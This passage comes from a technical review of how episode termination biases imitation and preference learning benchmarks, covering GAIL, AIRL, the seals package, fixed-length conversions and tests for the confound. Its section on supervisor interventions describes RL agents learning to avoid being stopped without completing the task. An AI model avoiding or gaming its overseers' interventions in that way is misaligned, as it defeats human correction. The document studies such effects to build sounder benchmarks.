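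This works because the two clips now contain different numbers of ordinary steps, so the constant no longer cancels. It depends on the judge caring that the agent has finished. A judge who considered only how the agent moved could push the constant in the wrong direction.

Knox and colleagues argue that people consider more than the rewards within a clip. If every step has a reward of −1, two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it have the same total reward, yet most people would prefer the first clip. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Regret can reveal the constant, because pacing in the corridor is a mistake if each step's reward is negative, whereas walking to the door is a mistake if it is positive. A program that models judgements this way can tell the two cases apart, provided that people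 do judge by regret and can recognise the best action.

The 2023 paper examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards. The program then learns a score for how good each action is compared with the best action in that state. Adding a constant to every score affects an agent that treats the scores as rewards and maximises their sum, but not one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Comparing the two agents therefore isolates the constant's effect.

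The researchers predicted the result from loops, paths that return to the state where they began. Without discounting, an agent that sums the scores will never end the episode if some loop has a positive total, because it can repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, it will always end the episode. They tested this in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of them.

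This is strong evidence that a bias for or against ending the episode caused the differences. But the two agents performed equally well in the other 93% of runs, so the bias often had no effect on the score. Adding steps in the absorbing state moved the scores closer to their correct level but did not fully correct them. The paper's main text and a figure caption contradict each other about which agent performed better as a result. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against termination is frequent even with these steps.

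### When a supervisor ends the episode

A person can also give feedback by stopping the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) treats such stops as an efficient way to learn what people want, while allowing for stops that don't match the task's reward. Here the ending is the feedback, so a designer can't simply remove it, but she still has to decide how the program records it.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests this decision on Lunar Lander. The agent started with a policy cloned from demonstrations. As it practised, a simulated supervisor, rather than a human, stopped the episode whenever an action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin.

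The training objective gives the agent −1 when the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for departing from the starting policy. This penalty matters because an agent can avoid stops without completing the task. When the supervisor objected only to fast descents near the ground, an agent trained solely to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

In the termination test, the researchers also set the reward for being stopped to zero. The agent then had nothing to learn from the stops and should have kept to its starting policy. But when the code recorded stops as terminations, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The paper shows the collapse in training curves but gives no figure for it. It counts a landing as successful if the episode scores at least 200 points.

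Termination had this effect because it removed all future value. Suppose the agent estimates that its current state is worth 5. If the supervisor stops it there without a penalty and the code records a termination, the learning target is 0. If the code records a truncation, the target is 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. With the −1 penalty restored, the targets would be −1 and 3.95, so recording a termination would unintentionally lower the target by 4.95, almost five times the intended penalty.

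This explanation holds only if continuing is worth more than zero, which the method's exact theory does not predict. In that theory, an agent that follows its starting policy incurs no penalty for departing from it, so it earns zero at every step once the stop penalty is removed, and a termination worth zero should make no difference. The practical version approximates the starting policy's probabilities and appears to adjust its bonus for random behaviour automatically, so these terms may no longer cancel. If they had left a negative value rather than a positive one, the agent would have had an incentive to get itself stopped. As in preference learning, the direction of the bias would depend on a constant that nobody chose.

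General instability is a less likely cause of the collapse. The researchers had chosen their training schedule by running the method with no reward for stops and checking that performance remained stable. They did see another collapse on HalfCheetah under that condition, but they traced it to the original formula for the starting policy's probabilities and used a corrected formula in their main experiments. The fall in the number of stops on Lunar Lander also suggests that termination was the cause. Plotting a run with truncation beside the failed run would have made the evidence more direct.

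The full method records stops as truncations and restores the −1 penalty. In a test probably also run on Lunar Lander, it succeeded in 99% of episodes, compared with 62% for a version without the penalty for departing from the starting policy. The method can therefore work with truncation, but the test doesn't measure how much truncation contributed, because both versions used the same supervisor and differed only in the departure penalty.

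Truncation also requires the agent to estimate the value of the state where the supervisor stopped it. If the supervisor always intervenes there, the estimate has to come from similar states and could be wrong. Mistaken stops also deprive the agent of later experience. When the supervisor wrongly stopped about 90% of otherwise acceptable episodes, the agent's success rate fell from 99% to 91%. When it wrongly stopped 99% of them, the success rate fell to 61%. Missed stops did much less damage. The agent still succeeded 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps where it should have stopped the agent.

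## Fixed-length benchmarks and tests for the confound

If designers can choose how episodes end, they can run every episode for the same number of steps, so that no agent can gain or lose reward by ending an episode early or prolonging it.

### The imitation library's rule

By default, the imitation library raises an error when someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or Christiano and colleagues' preference learner on a variable-horizon task. It exempts behavioural cloning and DAgger, which cannot exploit the stopping rule.

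Users can override the check by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The maintainers don't officially support training this way, and they will not optimise their algorithms for it because any improvement "would not represent real progress". They give three examples of when the override may be appropriate:

- A researcher wants to investigate the bias itself, for instance by comparing variable- and fixed-length versions of a task.
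- A developer wants to confirm that the code still runs on variable-horizon tasks.
- The stopping rule is trivial and the target behaviour is complex, as with the robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

Only the Rubik's cube exception allows a paper to claim that its algorithm imitates well, and applying it requires judging what counts as trivial. Hopper's stopping rule is also little more than a check for a fall, yet an agent with an untrained discriminator reached a third of the expert's score there. A constant-reward control would make the exception easier to apply. If the control scores no better than a random policy, the stopping rule alone probably gives an agent little useful information.

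The check compares episode lengths, so it may not detect a variable horizon until an episode ends early. In MountainCar, for example, an agent with survival bias may never reach the flag, so all its episodes may last 200 steps.

### What seals changes

The library's companion package of environments, seals, contains small diagnostic tasks, such as the EarlyTerm pair, and "renovated" versions of widely used benchmarks. To renovate a benchmark, Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020, *seals User Guide*) remove side channels that reveal the reward, including episode boundaries, and add to the observation any information needed to compute the reward.

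Gleave and colleagues had to make two changes to the simulated MuJoCo robots. They stopped episodes from ending when the robot falls or reaches another "unhealthy" state. This required an explicit setting for Hopper, Ant and Walker, but not for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which never end early. They also included the robot's position in every observation, because these robots are rewarded for moving forward. Gymnasium leaves out the torso's horizontal coordinates by default, so observations for one robot with 17 joints contain 348 numbers instead of 350.

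Gleave and colleagues tested the library's algorithms on these fixed-length tasks. The table gives average scores over five seeds:

| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 283 | 2,512 |
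| DAgger | 2,321 | 4,172 | 442 | 289 | 2,669 |

GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and came close on Walker, even though falls no longer ended the episode. This is good evidence that GAIL can learn these tasks from demonstrations without an advantage from the stopping rule. It beat cloning by 428 points on Hopper and 131 on Walker, but cloning was 436 points ahead on HalfCheetah. These gaps depend on how many demonstrations the cloned policy was trained on, so they are hard to compare with the gaps in earlier papers.

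AIRL did little better than a random policy on Ant and reached only about a quarter of the expert's level on Walker. Agents couldn't end episodes early, so an incentive to do so can't explain these failures. Wang had found that the AIRL reward also failed on these two robots when falls ended the episode. Something besides termination bias, which seemed the natural explanation, may have contributed to those failures too, although Wang tested only the reward formula and not the whole AIRL algorithm. Gleave and colleagues note that the original AIRL paper used a custom version of Ant and did not test Walker.

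The seals package may need some maintenance. The ecosyste.ms copy of its repository page, last updated in June 2025, lists the package as "early beta" and its latest change as September 2023.

### Converting CartPole

A designer can convert CartPole to a fixed length in five steps:

1. **Remove the stop.** The environment no longer reports a termination when the pole leans too far or the cart leaves the track. On its *Cart Pole* page, Gymnasium gives a range of only ±24 degrees for the pole's angle in the observation, so the designer has to widen that range as well.
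2. **Run every episode for 500 steps.** The code should record this time limit as a truncation.
3. **Define what happens after a fall.** The standard code treats any step after termination as undefined behaviour. The designer can freeze the pole where it fell or let the physics continue. CartPole has no floor, so the pole would then swing below the cart, and a skilled agent might swing it back up. Freezing is simpler, but it tells the agent that something decisive has happened.
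4. **Define the score after a fall.** Under the old rule of +1 per step, every policy would now score 500. The new rule could give +1 for each step within the original limits and 0 otherwise. If the physics continue, the code also has to treat an angle of 360 degrees as upright.
5. **Collect new demonstrations.** The designer needs recordings that last the full 500 steps. Old recordings that do so may still be usable in CartPole, provided the observations have not changed.

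The renovated MuJoCo tasks need new demonstrations in any case, because their observations contain extra numbers. HumanCompatibleAI's *ppo-seals-Hopper-v1*, for example, is an expert trained from scratch for a million steps on the fixed-length Hopper.

A calculation shows what the conversion achieves. One agent drops the pole after ten steps, and the other balances it for all 500. Suppose D is 0.5 while the pole is up and 0.1 after it has fallen. With γ = 0.99, the returns over the episode are:

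| Reward | Standard, drops the pole | Standard, balances | Fixed length, drops the pole | Fixed length, balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 6.6 | 68.9 | 16.1 | 68.9 |
| log D | −6.6 | −68.9 | −213.4 | −68.9 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | −197.3 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69 | 6.6 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Constant −0.69 | −6.6 | −68.9 | −68.9 | −68.9 |

In the standard task, log D gives a higher return for dropping the pole than for balancing it. In the fixed-length version, all three learned rewards give a higher return for balancing, and the constant rewards give both agents the same return. Any advantage for balancing must therefore come from what the discriminator learned from the demonstrations.

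### Converting a task that ends on success

MountainCar needs a different treatment because the designer has to decide what the car does after reaching the flag. For such tasks, seals provides a wrapper, which is code that changes how an existing environment behaves. After the car reaches the flag, the wrapper ignores the agent's actions, repeats the last observation and gives a fixed reward, zero by default. A car that takes 120 steps to reach the flag still scores −120, but its episode includes 80 more steps at the flag. The expert's demonstrations have to include these steps too.

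It is unclear what an agent should do during those 80 steps, a question amy12xx raises about fixed-length tasks in general in the 2022 blog post *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*. The actions have no effect, but a discriminator that sees them may reward the agent for copying whatever the expert happened to do. A designer can prevent this by recording the same dummy action for the expert and the agent. According to amy12xx, Orsini and colleagues did something similar by using a zero action in the absorbing state.

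Freezing the car at the flag has much the same effect as the absorbing-state repair. The environment still marks the moment of success, so part of the imitation maintainers' objection to that repair still applies. A designer starting from scratch could instead give the agent a reason to stay at the goal, as two tasks in *DERAIL* do without a special state for success. NoisyObs rewards the agent for reaching the centre of a small grid and staying there until step 15. ProcGoal lasts 30 steps and penalises the agent at each step for its distance from the goal.

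seals has a second wrapper that hides the end of an episode by starting a new attempt immediately. This can work for games, but it would ruin CartPole as a test. With the wrapper's default settings, an agent that dropped the pole every ten steps would keep getting a fresh, upright pole and would score +1 on all 500 steps, the same as an expert. In MountainCar, every policy would score −200 however often it reached the flag. A designer who uses automatic resets therefore has to write a new score, such as the number of falls or of successful climbs.

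### What conversion costs

The most immediate drawback of fixed-length episodes is that the agent gets fewer attempts at the task. An untrained CartPole agent that drops the pole after ten steps can make 10,000 attempts in 100,000 steps of the standard task, but only 200 in the fixed-length version. Chirra and colleagues kept variable lengths in their miniature games because fixing them made performance much worse.

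The extra steps also affect the discriminator. If the pole falls after ten of 500 steps, 98% of the agent's data comes from after the fall. The discriminator can identify these steps as the agent's without learning anything about how the expert balances. A horizon of 50 steps would lower the share to 80%, but the benchmark would no longer test whether the agent can keep the pole up for long.

Simulators may also behave strangely in states that the old stopping rule excluded. Hopper's rule ends episodes for extreme positions and velocities as well as for falls. Without it, the robot might earn points for speed by sliding along the ground or exploiting an error in the simulated physics. Researchers should watch recordings of high-scoring agents before trusting the new scores.

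Researchers also cannot compare scores on the fixed-length tasks with older scores on the variable-length ones. In Orsini and colleagues' variable-length version of Hopper, a random policy scored 18 and the expert scored 2,798. In the fixed-length seals version, the random policy scored −60 and the expert scored 2,631. The experts and the rules both differ between the two versions, so anyone who switches to the fixed-length task has to rerun all the baselines.

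Early termination is part of some real tasks. A drone that hits a tree can't keep flying, and somebody has to pick up a physical robot after it falls. A simulation that continues after a crash would test a different skill from the one engineers need.

### Leaks that remain at a fixed length

Information about the task can also leak through other channels. According to the ecosyste.ms copy of the repository page, seals gives Atari games a constant length, but most still show the score on screen. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* lists an addition that masks the score in seven games. The same code can hide other clues, such as the number of enemy ships left.

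Another channel is the record of extra information that an environment returns with each observation. amy12xx points out that this record can reveal whether an episode ended because of a time limit, and that some robotics tasks use it to report success. The automatic-reset wrapper in seals also reveals resets by default, because it stores the hidden final observation in the record. Only algorithms that read the record can use this information.

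Deleting the whole record could cause a different error. amy12xx shows that Stable Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, checks the record for a time-limit flag. If the flag is missing, the library treats the timeout as a termination and does not bootstrap past it. A designer should therefore hide the record from the reward model but let the learning algorithm read the flag.

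### Five tests for the confound

Researchers who keep a variable horizon can still test whether it affects their results, and some of the same tests can check a conversion. The tests overlap, but each can detect something that the others miss:

| Test | Result that signals a confound | What it would miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a constant positive and a constant negative reward | Either agent scores well above a random policy | Leaks that help only an agent with some other guidance | Published |
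| Pair two tasks with opposite goals and the same ending | The algorithm matches the expert on one task and does worse than random on the other | Information leaks, and confusion between good and bad endings | Published for a three-state task, inference for larger ones |
| Run variable- and fixed-length versions of one task | The ranking changes, or a lead over cloning shrinks sharply | Leaks present in both versions | Published, with an extra control that is an inference |
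| Report episode length beside return | Length moves to an extreme while the score per step stays far from the expert's | Agents whose episodes are as long as the expert's for the wrong reason | Inference |
| Compare how implementations handle end flags | The same transition produces different learning targets | A mistake or bias that all the implementations share | Inference from published rules |

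#### Constant rewards

The controls need both a positive and a negative constant reward because each detects a different kind of leak. On Jena and colleagues' simplest grid task, the agent trained with the positive reward never succeeded, while the one trained with the negative reward always did. The controls should use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same amount of training as the imitation learner.

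The size of the constant can matter because some algorithms, such as SAC, add a bonus for random behaviour. With four actions and a weight of 1, this bonus can reach 1.39 per step, so a control with a constant of −0.69 could receive a positive total on every step and learn to prolong episodes. Researchers should check the sign of the total after adding the bonus.

A control agent's failure to learn is weaker evidence about termination bias than its success. amy12xx tried several constant rewards on grid and maze tasks in which the agent learned from images, and the agents did not learn. The next test used a discriminator trained only on the agent's own data, which ended up giving a constant negative reward. An agent trained with it quickly learned tasks that end on success, while a version of GAIL that had the expert's observations failed. The information leaked by termination was therefore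 enough to solve the tasks, even though the constant-reward control had not revealed it. The experiments used only three seeds and limited tuning, so they can't establish why the two controls gave different results.

The same agent failed on a grid task where the episode could end at the goal or in lava, because a negative reward doesn't favour one ending over the other.

Researchers can also use constant rewards to check whether a task has been properly converted to fixed-length episodes. If it has, agents trained on a constant positive or negative reward should not reliably beat a random policy. If either does, episodes can still end early or the learning code is treating some steps as terminations. The check needs several seeds, because an agent with nothing to learn may still settle by chance on a policy that scores well.

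#### Opposite goals

*DERAIL*'s EarlyTerm tasks revealed opposite biases in implementations of the same algorithm. A researcher could build a similar pair of tasks from a larger environment by changing only the expert. In MountainCar, for example, one expert could drive to the flag while the other rocked back and forth in the valley without reaching it. The researcher would then score each agent by how closely it matched the expert it was trained to imitate.

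An algorithm might fail one of two tasks because that task is harder, rather than because of termination bias. Changing the reward from −log(1 − D) to log D would help to distinguish these explanations. If the algorithm then fails the other task instead, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

#### Two versions of one task

*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares GAIL on Lunar Lander with behavioural cloning, whose training the stopping rule can't affect. GAIL with the logarithmic reward led by 158 points when a crash ended the episode, but by only 70 when every episode ran to the time limit.

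The fixed-length task gives the agent fewer attempts in the same number of steps, which may explain some or all of a drop in score that would otherwise be attributed to losing the hint. To check this, the researcher can train another agent on the official reward in both versions. If its score falls by about as much as the imitation learner's, having fewer attempts is enough to explain the drop, and the researcher should repeat the experiment with more steps.

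It also helps to test each trained policy both with and without early endings. If an agent trained with early endings scores well in both tests, and the same algorithm trained without them scores badly in both, the endings affected what the agent learned. If an agent's score depends mainly on which test it is given, the scoring rule probably explains the difference.

#### Episode length

Average return can hide the difference between an agent that imitates the expert briefly and one that survives without imitating it. In the Hopper example where the cloned policy hops for 300 steps and then falls, a robot that stands still for the full episode scores higher. But the standing robot earns only 1 point per step, while the cloned policy and the expert earn 3, which shows that it isn't hopping.

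Researchers should plot the distribution of episode lengths as well as the average. An average of 500 steps could mean that every episode lasted about 500 steps, or that half ended almost immediately and half ran to a 1,000-step limit. If episodes can end in several ways, the paper should also state how often each occurred.

Comparing episode lengths can't reveal every confound. In CartPole, an agent trained on a constant positive reward and an agent that copies the expert can both last 500 steps and earn 1 point per step. The constant-reward control would show that an agent can get this score without learning from the expert.

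#### End flags

Before version 0.26, Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single flag for both terminations and timeouts. According to the Gymnasium paper, programs often used this flag to decide whether to bootstrap, and so treated timeouts as terminations. The current interface returns two flags, but an implementation can still combine them or read the wrong one.

A simple unit test can catch this by giving each implementation the same two transitions, one marked as a termination and the other as a truncation. If the reward is 0.69 and the estimated value of the next state is 69, the target should be 0.69 after the termination and about 69 after the truncation. Recording each implementation's reward at D = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would also show the reward's formula and sign. Implementations that use an absorbing state need a separate expected value for terminations.

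### How recent benchmarks end their episodes

*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) lists CartPole, MountainCar, Ant, Humanoid and Atari games as the most common imitation benchmarks. The standard versions all have episodes whose length depends on what the agent does. Gavenski and Rodrigues criticise these benchmarks mainly for being too simple or for testing agents under the same conditions they trained in.

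In the Labyrinth benchmark, an agent must find its way through mazes it has not seen before. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, as in MountainCar. The score is about 1 for the shortest route, and in a maze of five by five tiles, each extra step lowers the score by only 0.004. Reaching the goal therefore affects the score far more than the route does, so a constant negative reward would be a useful control. The best actions are known for every state, so researchers can also measure how often the agent chooses one of them instead of relying on the score.

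An optional version adds tiles of thin ice, which break and end the episode in failure. The example code sets Gymnasium's `terminated` flag when the agent reaches the goal, but sets `truncated` when it falls through the ice. An agent that follows Gymnasium's rule of bootstrapping after truncation would therefore do so after the fall, as if it could continue.

This could have a large effect on GAIL with a positive reward. Suppose continuing is worth 69, and the agent's network gives a broken tile the same value as its neighbours. The target would be about 68.3 for stepping onto the ice with D = 0.01, and 2.3 for reaching the goal with D = 0.9. With log D, the targets would be about −73 for the ice and −0.1 for the goal. The choice of flag could therefore make one formula look much safer than the other. This is a prediction from the example code, and confirming it would require running the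 algorithms.

Other recent papers differ in how they end episodes and whether they report it. Chirra and colleagues (2025) fixed the length of their robot tasks but not their games, and they explain why. *RAPID* (2025) states that a drone's flight ends at the goal or at a collision, and Scherer and colleagues (2026) state that an episode ends when the robot succeeds. Lessa and colleagues (2025) compare two learning algorithms but don't specify whether a fall ended the episode. These papers are too few to show what is usual in the field, but they show that variable lengths remain in use and that papers don't always report how episodes ended.

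### What to report when the length has to vary

Researchers who can't use fixed-length episodes should report every condition that ends an episode and whether the code records it as a termination or a truncation. They should also give the reward formula as implemented, including any added constant or limit, and the value assigned to the state after the episode ends. If they chose a constant separately for each task, they should explain what information they used to choose it.

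A paper should report the distribution of episode lengths for the agent, the expert and a random policy, and how often each kind of ending occurs. Alongside the official score, it should report a measure that does not depend on episode length. For a walking robot, this could be the average speed while upright or the difference between its joint movements and the expert's. If the paper compares an interactive method with behavioural cloning, it should state that only the interactive method could learn from the stopping rule.

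Controls trained with a constant positive reward and a constant negative reward belong in the main results table, next to the imitation methods. They need only extra training runs, not a new environment or demonstrations.
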